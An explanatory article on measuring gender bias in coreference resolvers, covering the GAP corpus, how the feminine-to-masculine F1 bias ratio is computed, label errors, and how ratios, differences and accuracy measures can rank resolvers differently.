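# Gender bias in coreference resolution: the ratio of feminine to masculine F1 scores

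## Coreference resolution and how gender enters it

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Researchers have written programs for it, called coreference resolvers, since the 1970s. Other software uses their output to answer questions, summarize documents, translate or collect facts. Many resolvers link "he" to the right person more often than they do "she". In *Mind the GAP* (2018), Webster, Recasens and colleagues at Google proposed a simple measure of this difference, the bias ratio, which is a resolver's F1 score on feminine pronouns (she, her, hers) divided by its F1 score on masculine ones (he, him, his). A ratio of 1 means that the resolver does equally well on both, and a ratio below 1 means that it does better on masculine pronouns. They also released GAP, a gender-balanced collection of Wikipedia passages on which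 to compute the ratio.

### Mentions, antecedents and clusters

A mention is any name, noun phrase or pronoun that refers to someone or something. The sentence "Anna phoned Ruth when she got home" contains three mentions of people. "She" refers back to one of the two names, which is called its antecedent. All the mentions of one person form a cluster, so a resolver must return either {Anna, she} and {Ruth}, or {Anna} and {Ruth, she}. The grammar allows both, but many readers will lean towards Anna because people tend to take the subject of a sentence as the one under discussion.

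If David takes Ruth's place, the pronoun alone settles the matter. Gender is a simple and usually reliable clue, and a resolver that ignored it would make needless mistakes. But to use it, a program has to estimate the gender of each candidate, and English nouns and names seldom mark gender. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, give the example "Maryam has a theorem. She is exciting." To use gender here, a program has to have learned that Maryam is a woman's name. Gender doesn't help when both candidates are women. In one of Webster and colleagues' examples, a curler named Fujisawa joined Mari Motohashi's team and so moved back to Kitami, where "she" had spent her junior days. A resolver has to identify "she" as Fujisawa from other clues, such as the words "moving back".

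### Precision, recall and F1

To score a resolver, evaluators compare its links with those of human annotators. A true positive (TP) is a link that the annotators also made, a false positive (FP) is a link that they did not make, and a false negative (FN) is one of their links that the resolver missed. Precision is the share of the resolver's links that are right. Recall is the share of the right links that the resolver found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

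Precision P = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall R = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a text has 100 pronouns, each with one correct name, and a resolver links 70 of them, 56 correctly. Each of the 14 wrong links counts as a false positive and, because it leaves the correct name unlinked, also as a false negative. The 30 pronouns that the resolver did not link bring the false negatives to 44. Precision is then 0.80, recall 0.56 and F1 about 0.66. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a resolver cannot get a high F1 by linking only the easiest pronouns. If it linked only the ten easiest, all correctly, its precision would be 1, its recall 0.1 and its F1 0.18.

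The scores that developers usually publish are broader than this. The standard one, CoNLL F1, averages three ways of comparing whole clusters. The first counts shared links, the second measures how far each mention's predicted cluster overlaps its true one, and the third scores the best pairing of predicted and true clusters. A resolver can do well on all three and still handle pronouns poorly, because repeated names are easy to match and make up much of an ordinary corpus. The average also doesn't show whether a resolver handles "she" as well as "he", so measuring that requires scoring the pronouns separately.

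### Where resolvers take in gender

Resolvers fall into three broad families. Rule-based programs apply hand-written rules in a fixed order. Feature-based programs describe each possible link with a long list of simple properties and learn from annotated text how much weight to give each one. Neural programs learn the descriptions as well as the weights, starting from numerical representations of words. All three use gender, but only rule-based programs do so explicitly.

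*Deterministic Coreference Resolution Based on Entity-Centric, Precision-Ranked Rules* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes in full the Stanford system, the best-known rule-based resolver. The system first finds the mentions and assigns attributes to each, marking "a girl" as female and singular, for example. It then makes ten passes, starting with the most precise rules and ending with the least precise. An early pass links identical strings, and the last one handles most pronouns. For each pronoun, it goes through the candidates in order and takes the first one within three sentences that agrees in gender, number and other attributes. A mention with no recorded gender can match a pronoun of any gender. Lee and colleagues point out that a missing attribute lowers precision by letting wrong antecedents through, while a wrong attribute lowers recall by blocking the right one. If the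 system lists a noun as male only, that pass cannot link it to a "she" that refers to it, even when the rest of the sentence makes the link clear.

Much therefore depends on where the attributes come from. The Stanford system takes its genders from ready-made word lists, chiefly one by Bergsma and Lin (2006), in *Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution*. They built it without human labels, from 85 gigabytes of news articles gathered from the web over one year. Their starting point was that some grammatical patterns nearly always connect two mentions of the same person. In "John needs his friend", "his" is normally John; in "John needs his support", it normally is not. To find the reliable patterns, Bergsma and Lin looked at cases with a pronoun at both ends and counted how often the two matched (he and his) and how often they did not (he and her). For a pattern p the measure is

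C(p) = N_S / (N_S + N_D)

where N_S counts the matching pairs and N_D the mismatched ones. They then took the patterns with a high C(p) and, each time one of them joined a noun to a gendered pronoun, added one to the noun's count for that gender.

The resulting list covers more than three million nouns. "President" is 94.1% masculine and 3.0% feminine, with small remainders for neuter and plural. The method also makes errors, such as rating "wife" 9.9% masculine. More seriously, the counts reflect whom journalists wrote about in one particular year, not who does the job. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compares the list with US employment statistics. The two correlate across occupations (r = 0.67), but the list's figures for women are systematically lower. Mentions of "manager" are 5.18% female in the list, while 38.5% of American managers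 were women. In the paper's own tests, a rule-based, a feature-based and a neural resolver never linked "she" to "the manager". Because a resolver has to pick one antecedent, a partial skew in the data can become total in the output. The list was also widely distributed, since the organizers of the field's main competitions in 2011 and 2012 gave it to participants.

Feature-based resolvers can learn about gender without a rule or a list. Durrett and Klein (2013), in *Easy Victories and Uphill Battles in Coreference Resolution*, built one that uses mostly surface facts, such as the main noun of a candidate, the words on either side and the distance to the pronoun. Their program also combines each fact with the pronoun in question, so "the candidate's main noun is *president*, and the pronoun is *she*" becomes a separate feature. Training sets its weight according to how often such links occur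 in the annotated text. Without these combinations, the system's CoNLL score fell from 60.1 to 57.1. Adding hand-written checks on person, number, gender and animacy brought it back to 59.5, so the combinations had been supplying mostly the same information as the checks, and slightly more. However, how well the program handles gender depends on its training examples. Durrett and Klein ignored the identity of words that occur fewer than 20 times in the training set, but a noun just above that threshold may have appeared with "she" once or twice, or never. Rudinger and colleagues warn that such a model can be badly overconfident on rare occupations.

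In neural resolvers gender is harder to locate. The model that Kenton Lee and colleagues published in 2017, which Jurafsky and Martin use as their worked example, considers every stretch of text up to about ten words long. For a stretch i and an earlier stretch j it computes

s(i, j) = m(i) + m(j) + c(i, j)

where m measures how much a stretch looks like a mention and c how well j would serve as the antecedent of i. "No antecedent" has a fixed score of 0, so the program makes a link only if some candidate scores above zero. Nothing in the formula stands for gender. It comes in through the word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word and that developers train beforehand on large amounts of raw text. Words that keep similar company get similar vectors, and earlier research had found the vector for "man" closer to "programmer" than the vector for "woman". Zhao, Wang and colleagues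 (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, group the vectors with the noun list as biased resources, and keep them apart from the other suspect, the annotated corpus on which the resolver learns its task. The distinction has a practical use, because a developer can replace a noun list or a set of vectors and leave the corpus alone, or the other way round.

### Men and women in the training text

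For most English resolvers that corpus is OntoNotes, roughly a million words of news, magazine text, broadcasts, conversation and web pages with coreference marked by hand. Webster and colleagues collected the share of feminine pronouns in it and in several smaller sets:

| Corpus | Feminine share of gendered pronouns |
|---|---|
| OntoNotes, test set | under 25% |
| OntoNotes, training and development sets | under 20% in each |
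| WikiCoref (30 whole Wikipedia articles) | 12% |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution Dataset, training set | 27% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge datasets | 28% and 33% |

Zhao and colleagues counted people instead of pronouns and found a similar imbalance. Over 80% of the entities in OntoNotes that a gendered pronoun refers to are male. Using a list of more than 900 job titles, they also found that male mentions were more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a title, a pattern that held across the genres in the corpus. A resolver trained on OntoNotes therefore gets few examples of "she", and even fewer in which "she" refers to someone with a job title such as chairman, minister or analyst.

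The imbalance is a plausible cause of the lower scores, but pronoun counts cannot establish that it is. A scarce pronoun can even be easier to resolve at test time, because in a news story with five men and one woman, "she" has only one sensible antecedent. Webster and colleagues did not address which data and modeling choices produce the bias.

### An accuracy gap and a stereotype gap

"Gender bias" has two meanings in this literature. One is an accuracy gap, where the resolver is right less often for one gender than for the other across all test items. The bias ratio measures this gap. The other is a stereotype gap, where the resolver does better when a pronoun matches the majority gender of the occupation it refers to ("the physician ... he") than when it does not ("the physician ... she"). Zhao and colleagues use the second definition, and their test set, WinoBias, compares these two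 conditions, which they call pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical. WinoBias sentences identify people only by occupation, whereas the candidate antecedents in GAP are names.

A resolver can have either gap without the other. One resolver might get "she" right in 90 of 100 sentences about nurses and 50 of 100 about physicians, and "he" right in 50 of 100 about nurses and 90 of 100 about physicians. Each gender comes to 140 out of 200. If the program links every pronoun to someone, F1 equals accuracy here and the bias ratio is 1, yet the stereotype gap is 40 percentage points. A ratio near 1 is therefore not evidence that a resolver is free of stereotypes. Another resolver might be right on 60% of feminine pronouns and 75% of masculine ones, regardless of occupation. Its ratio is 0.8, and it has no stereotype gap.

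The accuracy gap matters because other programs use the resolver's output. A program that fills a database from encyclopedia articles can get Marie Curie's birthplace from the sentence "She was born in Warsaw" only if a resolver has linked "she" to her name. Jurafsky and Martin note that a cluster with all the right pronouns but no name is useless for this purpose. If such links fail more often for women, their entries will be missing more facts. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé III (2021) give two more examples: search engines that rank pages partly by how often they refer to a person, and software that extracts facts from job applications. An earlier version of the paper (2019) describes a résumé reader that misses a man's earlier jobs because he changed his pronouns when he transitioned.

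These harms have been argued for but not measured. Cao and Daumé III call the harms they describe hypothetical, and concede that tying coreference errors to harm is "less straightforward" than for software that people use directly, because the resolver is one component among several. Webster and colleagues cite the filling of databases as a reason to want fairer resolvers, but did not study effects on other systems. Jurafsky and Martin cite an *El País* article about a female professor whom machine translation turned into "he", and they attribute the mistake to faulty coreference. This case shows that the error can reach a reader, but not how often it does, or how many facts about women a database would lose at a bias ratio of 0.9.

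## The GAP corpus and the calculation of the ratio

GAP, short for "gendered ambiguous pronouns", consists of 4,454 snippets from English Wikipedia. Each snippet has one target pronoun and two marked names, and half of the target pronouns are feminine. Human raters decided whether the pronoun refers to the first name, the second name or neither. The bias ratio is a resolver's F1 score on the feminine half divided by its F1 score on the masculine half. Some mistakes count twice as much as others in calculating these scores.

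### Finding hard pronouns in Wikipedia

Webster and colleagues took their text from Wikipedia because so much language software already uses it. They knew about its own imbalances. Fewer than 15% of its biographies are about women, and women's biographies are more likely than men's to mention marriage or divorce. Their program searched the encyclopedia for places where two names of the same gender stand close to a singular pronoun that could refer to either person. It looked for three patterns:

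| Order | Example |
|---|---|
| Name, name, pronoun | Near the end of a race, Nancy tried to pull Hind down by the arm in "an attempt to drop her" |
| Name, pronoun, name | McFerran owned a horse farm. "After his death in 1885, John E. Green acquired the farm" |
| Pronoun, name, name | "Judging that he is suitable to join the team, Butcher injects Hughie" |

In the pattern where the pronoun came last, both names had to be in one sentence, with the pronoun in that sentence or the next. In the other two patterns, the pronoun had to be in an opening subordinate clause ("Judging that he ...") or be a possessive in an opening prepositional phrase ("After his death"). When the pronoun came between the names, this rule reduced the tendency for it to refer to the first name. The program also skipped reflexive pronouns such as "herself", pairs of names with the same main word, and passages where a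 third person matching the pronoun's gender came between the pronoun and the two names.

The search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. Webster and colleagues equalized the numbers by oversampling, keeping a much larger share of the feminine snippets than of the masculine ones. They also reduced the ratio of snippets in which the pronoun comes last to those with the other two patterns combined from 7:1 to 3:1. They took at most three snippets per article for each gender. Finally, they balanced snippets that mention the person the article is about against snippets that do not, so that a program could not do well by always choosing that person.

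Both candidates in a GAP snippet have the same gender as the pronoun, so a resolver cannot use gender to choose between them, though a wrong entry in its word list can still make it reject the correct candidate. The snippets were also chosen to be hard, so a resolver's F1 on GAP does not measure how well it handles most pronouns in an ordinary article, which are easier.

### Three raters per snippet

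Webster and colleagues selected 8,604 snippets for labeling and showed each one to three raters, with at least 50 words of the preceding text where the article section had that much. The raters were not linguists. They chose among five labels, and the majority decided:

| Majority label | Before filtering | In the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| First name | 2,913 | 1,979 |
| Second name | 3,047 | 1,985 |
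| Neither | 1,614 | 490 |
| Both | 1,016 | 0 |
| Not sure | 14 | 0 |

All three raters agreed in 73% of cases, two of the three in 25%, and none in 2%. The usual summary of such figures is Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of rater pairs that agree. All three pairs of raters agree in 73% of cases and one of the three agrees in another 25%, so P_o is 0.73 + 0.25/3, or 0.813. P_e is the share of pairs that would agree if raters picked labels at random in their overall proportions, which is about 0.289 based on the counts in the table. The result is 0.74, the value that Webster and colleagues published, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also gave 30 snippets to an expert linguist, who agreed with the raters on 28 and judged one of the other two truly ambiguous.

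Webster and colleagues then filtered out almost half of the snippets. They removed some for technical faults, such as a missing sentence break. They also removed the "both" snippets, which are not ambiguous because a resolver is right whichever name it picks. Many of these were feminine, often because a woman appeared under both a stage name and a married name. This left more masculine snippets than feminine ones, so they discarded masculine snippets until the numbers were equal again. They also limited each article to one snippet per pronoun form, so an article could supply one "his" and one "him" but not two of either.

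The 4,454 remaining snippets contain two marked names each, which makes 8,908 pronoun-name pairs, the size usually given for GAP. The two pairs in a snippet are not independent, because the pronoun can refer to at most one of the names. Webster and colleagues divided the corpus into development and test sets of 2,000 snippets each and a validation set of 454, and kept all snippets from the same article in the same set. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a copy with each snippet's text, pronoun, two names, their positions, the URL of the source article and a true-or-false label for each name.

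The test set, on which developers report their results, has 1,000 feminine and 1,000 masculine snippets. Attree (2019), in *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns Shared Task*, counted 918 snippets in which the pronoun refers to the first of the two names, 855 in which it refers to the second, and 227 in which it refers to neither. Only about one snippet in nine therefore tests whether a resolver can reject both names.

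### Errors in the labels

Some of the labels are wrong. Attree changed 77 of the 2,000 test labels, correcting only those where the snippet itself made the right answer clear. Other entrants in a 2019 competition based on GAP compiled a separate list. *Resolving Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns with BERT* (Ionita, Kashnitsky and colleagues, 2019) reports that this list contained 66 corrections to the test set, 39 of them to feminine snippets and 27 to masculine ones.

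A difference of twelve labels in a thousand is small, but so are the gender gaps of the best programs. Ionita and colleagues' programs, which use Google's language model BERT, had bias ratios of about 0.97 with the original labels and close to 1 with the corrected ones. Ionita and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in F1 and accuracy came from mislabeled snippets. They had a stake in the corrections because their own programs were being scored against these labels, but Attree's independent corrections also show more errors in the feminine half. Attree used the errors in the original labels to estimate human performance, and got an F1 of 97.2% on masculine snippets and 96.1% on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.99. On those figures, even a resolver that made no mistakes would fall slightly short of parity when scored against the original labels.

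### How much help the resolver gets

GAP has four settings, which combine two choices. One is whether the resolver may use the source article. In the snippet-context setting, it may use only the snippet. In the page-context setting, it may also use the article's web address, which gives access to the title and the rest of the page. Pronouns in an article often refer to the person named in its title.

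The other choice is whether the resolver is given the two candidate names. In the harder setting, it gets plain text and has to find the names itself. In the gold-two-mention setting, it gets the two names and only has to choose the first, the second or neither. When Webster and colleagues had a program pick a name at random on the development set, its F1 was 41.5% when it chose from all the names it could find and 49.0% when it chose from only the two marked names. Scores from different settings should therefore not be compared directly.

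In 2018 Webster and colleagues asked other researchers to use the marked names only to report their answers, not as input. But in the competition a year later, described in *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns (GAP) Shared Task*, Webster, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2019) gave entrants both the names and the article's address, which is the easiest of the four settings. They scored the entries on 760 new snippets on which all three raters agreed, and mixed these with 11,599 unlabeled ones so that nobody could win by labeling the snippets by hand. They ranked the entries by log loss and did not score the two genders separately, so a program could be much worse on one gender and still win. To encourage fairness, they instead kept the balance of masculine and feminine snippets secret. Ionita and colleagues objected that such a ranking does not reward a program for treating the genders equally.

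### From answers to an F1 score

To score a resolver on GAP, an evaluator turns its output for each snippet into two yes-or-no answers, one for whether the pronoun refers to the first name and one for whether it refers to the second. The program *evaluate_gap.py* does this to connect a neural resolver to Google's official scoring script. After the resolver returns its clusters for a snippet, the program finds the cluster that contains the first name, matching names by their main words. It records "true" if the target pronoun is in that cluster and "false" otherwise. It then does the same for the second name and passes both answers to the scoring script.

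The possible outcomes are:

| The resolver links the pronoun to | If one listed name is right | If neither is right |
|---|---|---|
| The right name only | 1 true positive | (cannot occur) |
| One wrong listed name | 1 false positive and 1 false negative | 1 false positive |
| Both listed names | 1 true positive and 1 false positive | 2 false positives |
| An unlisted name, or nobody | 1 false negative | no error |

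This follows the rule of Webster and colleagues, who counted a true positive if the pronoun's cluster contained the correct name and a false positive if it contained the incorrect one. When an unlisted name scores higher than both listed ones, Vid Kocijan's separate scoring program, *scorer.py*, gives the same result, counting a false negative for the correct name and a true negative for the other.

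True negatives do not enter the F1 formula, so correctly rejecting a name avoids a penalty but does not raise the score. The rule is also lenient towards resolvers that link too much. On the test set, a program that put every target pronoun in one cluster with both listed names would have 1,773 true positives, 2,227 false positives and no false negatives, for an F1 of 61.4%. Two of the four resolvers that Webster and colleagues tested on the development set scored lower. A program that chose one of the two names at random would get about 47%.

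The bias ratio follows directly:

B = F1 on feminine snippets / F1 on masculine snippets

For a resolver that links each pronoun to at most one person, the table also leads to a more convenient form of F1. In one half of the test set, let N be the number of snippets in which a listed name is right, c the number of these that the resolver gets right, w the number in which it picks the wrong listed name, and e the number of false links in snippets where neither name is right. The true positives are then c, the false positives w + e and the false negatives N − c, so

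F1 = 2c / (N + c + w + e)

N already includes every snippet that the resolver fails to get right. A wrong listed name adds a further penalty through w, but a wrong unlisted name does not, because unlisted names no longer appear in the formula.

### A worked example

For example, an invented resolver might run on a test set with 900 feminine and 900 masculine snippets in which the pronoun refers to one of the listed names. For simplicity, the resolver makes no false links in the other snippets, so e is 0.

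On the feminine snippets, the system gets 540 right and picks the wrong listed name in 150. In the remaining 210, it chooses an unlisted name or nobody. Its F1 is 1080 / (900 + 540 + 150) = 1080/1590, or 67.9%. On the masculine snippets, it gets 600 right and again picks the wrong listed name in 150, so its F1 is 1200/1650, or 72.7%. The bias ratio is 0.679 / 0.727 = 0.93.

Suppose the resolver instead picked a wrong unlisted name in the 150 feminine snippets where it had picked the wrong listed name. It would still resolve 540 feminine pronouns correctly and attach those 150 to the wrong woman, but w would fall to 0, feminine F1 would rise to 1080/1440 = 75.0%, and the ratio would become 1.03.

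| | Right | Wrong listed name | Unlisted name or nobody | F1 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 600 | 150 | 150 | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| Feminine, first version | 540 | 150 | 210 | 67.9% | 60.0% |
| Feminine, second version | 540 | 0 | 360 | 75.0% | 60.0% |

A resolver that seemed to favor men now seems to favor women, although it gets as many pronouns right as before. If we compare the shares of correct answers instead of the F1 scores, the ratio is 0.90 in both versions.

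### The case for accuracy

*The Gap on GAP* (Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2021) recommends replacing F1 with accuracy when measuring bias, mainly because F1 can penalize equally wrong answers differently. Its example is a GAP snippet that begins "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her". The right answer is Kathleen, and the other listed name is Theresa. Choosing Theresa counts as both a false positive and a false negative, while choosing Myra, which is just as wrong, counts only as a false negative. Which visitor is listed is unrelated to how well a resolver handles women's names, so the extra penalty adds noise to the ratio.

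Kocijan and colleagues marked every personal name in the test set by hand and found about six per snippet on average, somewhat more in the feminine half, so a program has many opportunities to choose a name other than the two listed. It can't do this in the gold-two-mention setting, where it can choose only between the listed names and "neither", though a wrong name still lowers the score more than a wrong "neither".

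Their alternative, the accuracy ratio, uses only the snippets in which one of the listed names is right, so it excludes the 227 test snippets in which neither is. For each gender, they compute the share of the included snippets that a resolver gets right, then divide the feminine share by the masculine one. Each share is true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives, which is recall, so the accuracy ratio is a ratio of recalls.

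Accuracy discards some information along with the noise. Suppose one resolver leaves a difficult "she" unlinked and another links it to the wrong woman. Accuracy treats these errors alike, but a program that fills a database would miss a fact in the first case and record a false one in the second. F1 counts the false link, though only when the wrong woman is one of the two listed names. Accuracy also ignores false links in the 227 omitted snippets. If the invented resolver had made 40 such links in the feminine half and none in the masculine half, its first F1 ratio would have dropped from 0.93 to 0.91, while its accuracy ratio would have stayed at 0.90. Accuracy is also based on the assumption that a resolver names one person, so the program that links every pronoun to both listed names would score 100%.

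For a simple program that always picks the nearest name, Kocijan and colleagues found an F1 ratio of 0.85 and an accuracy ratio of 0.78. The two ratios were closer for sixteen published resolvers, never differing by more than 0.04. The accuracy ratio was lower than the F1 ratio for fourteen of these resolvers and the same for two. A difference of 0.10, as in the worked example, is possible but does not seem to be typical.

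F1 ratios are usually closer to 1, which Kocijan and colleagues take as a sign that noise makes F1 less sensitive. That may be part of the explanation, but F1 also shrinks differences in recall when there is no noise. A resolver that made no false links would have a precision of 1 and an F1 of 2R / (1 + R), where R is its recall. If its recall were 60.0% on feminine snippets and 66.7% on masculine ones, its F1 scores would be 75% and 80%. The ratio of the F1 scores would be 0.94, while the ratio of the recalls would be 0.90. The same resolver can therefore have an F1 ratio of 0.94 and an accuracy ratio of 0.90.

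Accuracy is better for comparing genders when a resolver has to find the names itself, because it does not depend on which wrong name was on the list. F1 is still worth reporting, since it reflects at least some of the false links. Attree, Ionita and colleagues, and the competition's organizers used F1, so most comparisons with earlier work have to rely on it.

The choice of measure affects the ratio far more when the measure also takes a program's confidence into account. Log loss, the competition's official measure, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a program gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the total. Because lower values are better, Ionita and colleagues inverted the ratio, dividing the masculine loss by the feminine loss. With the original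 labels, their combined program had a ratio of 0.97 on both F1 and accuracy, but the same predictions had a ratio of 0.77 on log loss.

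## How to read the ratio and how precise it is

A bias ratio of 0.89 means that a resolver's feminine F1 is 89% of its masculine F1. The ratio does not show how high either score is, so a resolver with an F1 of 30% on both genders has a ratio of exactly 1. Subtracting one score from the other, or comparing how far each falls short of 100%, can change which of two resolvers looks more even-handed. On a test set the size of GAP's, a resolver that handles both genders equally well can easily get a ratio of 0.98 by chance.

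### Ratio, difference and shortfall

Attree lists GAP test scores for several programs. The neural resolver that Kenton Lee and colleagues published in 2017 has an F1 of 67.7% on masculine snippets and 60.0% on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.89. ProBERT, Attree's adaptation of BERT, scores 90.8% and 88.6%, a ratio of 0.98, though it had the easier task because it received the two candidate names. ProBERT also looks much fairer when we subtract the scores, with a difference of 2.2 points between the genders, compared with 7.7 for the older resolver.

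The older resolver and ProBERT have the same relative gender gap when measured by how far their F1 scores fall short of 100%. The older resolver falls short by 32.3 points on masculine snippets and 40.0 on feminine ones, which is 1.24 times as much. ProBERT does far better on both, falling short by 9.2 and 11.4 points, but its feminine shortfall is also 1.24 times its masculine one.

To see why the ratio rose anyway, write M and F for the two F1 scores as fractions and k for the feminine shortfall divided by the masculine one, (1 − F) / (1 − M). Then

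B = F / M = 1 − (k − 1)(1 − M) / M

As M grows, (1 − M) / M shrinks towards 0 and B moves towards 1, even if k never changes. With k fixed at 1.24, the values are:

| Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | Difference in points | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.0% | 12.0 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 62.8% | 7.2 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 75.2% | 4.8 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 87.6% | 2.4 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 93.8% | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.2 | 1.00 |

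Two programs can also have the same ratio but differ in how their feminine and masculine shortfalls compare. RefReader, a 2019 program in Attree's table, has a masculine F1 of 72.8% and a feminine F1 of 71.4%. Its ratio is 0.98, like ProBERT's, but its feminine shortfall is only 1.05 times the masculine one.

This behavior also occurs outside pronoun resolution. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, gives the example of an exam that 20% of one group and 37% of another fail. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the first group fails, about 13% of the second group will fail, assuming that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution. The ratio of pass rates improves from 0.79 to 0.92, while the ratio of failure rates worsens from 1.85 to 2.60. Because the candidates have not changed, Scanlan concludes that neither ratio alone can show whether the underlying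 gap between two groups has changed. Scanlan instead estimates how many standard deviations apart two normal distributions would have to be to produce the two rates, which for the exam is about 0.5 at both pass marks.

The same calculation gives 0.21 for the 2017 resolver and 0.12 for ProBERT. It is only a rough guide, since F1 is not a simple share of correct answers and nobody has shown that pronoun difficulty is normally distributed. But it suggests that the ratio rose from 0.89 to 0.98 partly because the gap really narrowed and partly because accuracy increased.

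### Higher scores and a lower ratio

Attree's stronger program, GREP, adds the output of existing coreference resolvers to ProBERT as extra evidence. Masculine F1 rises from 90.8% to 94.0% and feminine F1 from 88.6% to 91.1%, but the ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.97. The ratio rises only if feminine F1 grows by a larger percentage than masculine F1, and here feminine F1 grew by 2.8% and masculine F1 by 3.5%. Attree notes that GREP is better for both genders and attributes the lower ratio to the larger masculine gain.

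| | 2017 resolver | ProBERT | GREP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine F1 | 67.7% | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| Feminine F1 | 60.0% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| Bias ratio | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difference in points | 7.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Feminine shortfall / masculine shortfall | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| Odds ratio | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The odds ratio in the table is F / (1 − F) divided by M / (1 − M). GREP is the least equal of the three programs by this measure, although its bias ratio is close to ProBERT's.

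Whether GREP is an improvement depends on what its user wants. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) distinguishes fairness between groups from the welfare of each group. A gap or a ratio can measure the first, and the paper recommends looking at the lowest group score for the second. That score is 91.1% for GREP and 88.6% for ProBERT. Someone filling a database with facts about women would lose fewer facts with GREP, despite its lower ratio.

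A result from medical statistics helps to tell when the choice of measure matters. In *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, Shannin and Brumback (2022) proved that whenever the ratio of death rates and the ratio of survival rates rank two disparities the same way, the difference and the odds ratio rank them that way too. The two ratios can conflict, as they did for COVID-19 patients in Mexico and Italy in June 2020. Among people in their forties, 7.5% died in Mexico and 0.9% in Italy; among people in their sixties, 25.3% and 10.6% died. The ratio of death rates was larger for the younger group (8.33 against 2.39), but the ratio of survival rates was larger for the older one (1.20 against 1.07).

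Their proof holds for any four numbers between 0 and 1, so it covers F1 scores. Between ProBERT and GREP, the ratio of scores and the ratio of shortfalls both moved away from parity, so the difference and the odds ratio must have too. Between the 2017 resolver and ProBERT, the ratio of scores improved while the ratio of shortfalls stayed the same, so whether there was an improvement depends on the measure.

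The ratio and the difference can also show opposite trends in the gap between two groups. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, note that this can happen when the rates in both groups rise or fall together. If a resolver's masculine F1 rose from 50% to 80% and its feminine F1 from 45% to 73%, the ratio would improve from 0.90 to 0.91, but the difference would grow from 5 points to 7.

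### Arguments over the right measure

Researchers who study fairness in other kinds of software disagree about ratios. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) advises against them. The survey tests several measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination, using 10,000 records at a time and averaging over 100 runs. When favorable decisions were rare, the ratios indicated heavy discrimination in data that contained almost none. Few GAP scores are low enough for this to be a concern. Žliobaitė also objects that ratios are not symmetric, which does apply to GAP. A resolver that scores 75% on masculine snippets and 60% on feminine ones has a ratio of 0.80, and a resolver with those scores reversed has a ratio of 1.25. The average of the two ratios is 1.025, as if the resolvers together slightly favored women. Taking logarithms solves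 this, because ln 0.80 and ln 1.25 are −0.22 and +0.22, which average to zero.

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, defends using ratios of error rates rather than success rates. Than argues that the difference between error rates can hide a large relative harm when errors are rare. A gap of two percentage points means little if the error rates are 40% and 42%, but if they are 1% and 3%, one group's error rate is three times the other's. Than concedes that trivial fluctuations can dominate the ratio when both error rates are tiny, and so sets a minimum for the denominator.

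Attree's estimate of human performance shows why a floor is useful. The human shortfalls are 2.8 points on masculine snippets and 3.9 on feminine ones, a ratio of 1.39. By that measure people are less fair than ProBERT, though their two scores differ by only 1.1 points because of a few mislabeled snippets.

The normalized difference that Žliobaitė recommends and Than's ratio of shortfalls rank resolvers in the same order. The normalized difference divides the gap between the groups by the largest gap possible at the same overall success rate. GAP's feminine and masculine halves are equal in size, so a resolver that averages 90% can have a gap of at most 20 points, with 100% on one gender and 80% on the other. Its two shortfalls from 100% also add up to 20 points. As long as the average is above 50%, the measure therefore equals (k − 1) / (k + 1), which increases with k, the ratio of shortfalls.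 The normalized difference is 0.11 for both the 2017 resolver and ProBERT, and 0.19 for GREP.

Evaluators of face recognition have faced the same choice between differences and ratios, and an international standard from 2024 calls for both and prescribes no single summary. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, show how the two can conflict. They asked nine AI models whether two photographs showed the same person and compared false matches across four ethnic groups. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had the smallest difference between its best and worst group, two percentage points. But by the Gini coefficient, a relative measure of inequality, it was less fair (0.092) than Qwen2-VL-2B (0.059), whose answers were close to guesswork. Öztürk and colleagues warn that poor models can seem fair because they perform equally badly for every group.

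It is also easy to set a pass mark for a ratio. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favored group's rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how this rule became a general convention in fairness research. It is a poor test for resolvers, because one with a masculine F1 of 90% could score as low as 72% on feminine snippets and still pass, even though it would fall short of a perfect score by nearly three times as much. The rule also works only when a higher rate is better for the group. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) applies it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS passed the ratio test but failed several tests that use differences, because a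 positive prediction harms the defendant and the ratio test only detects when a group gets too few positive predictions.

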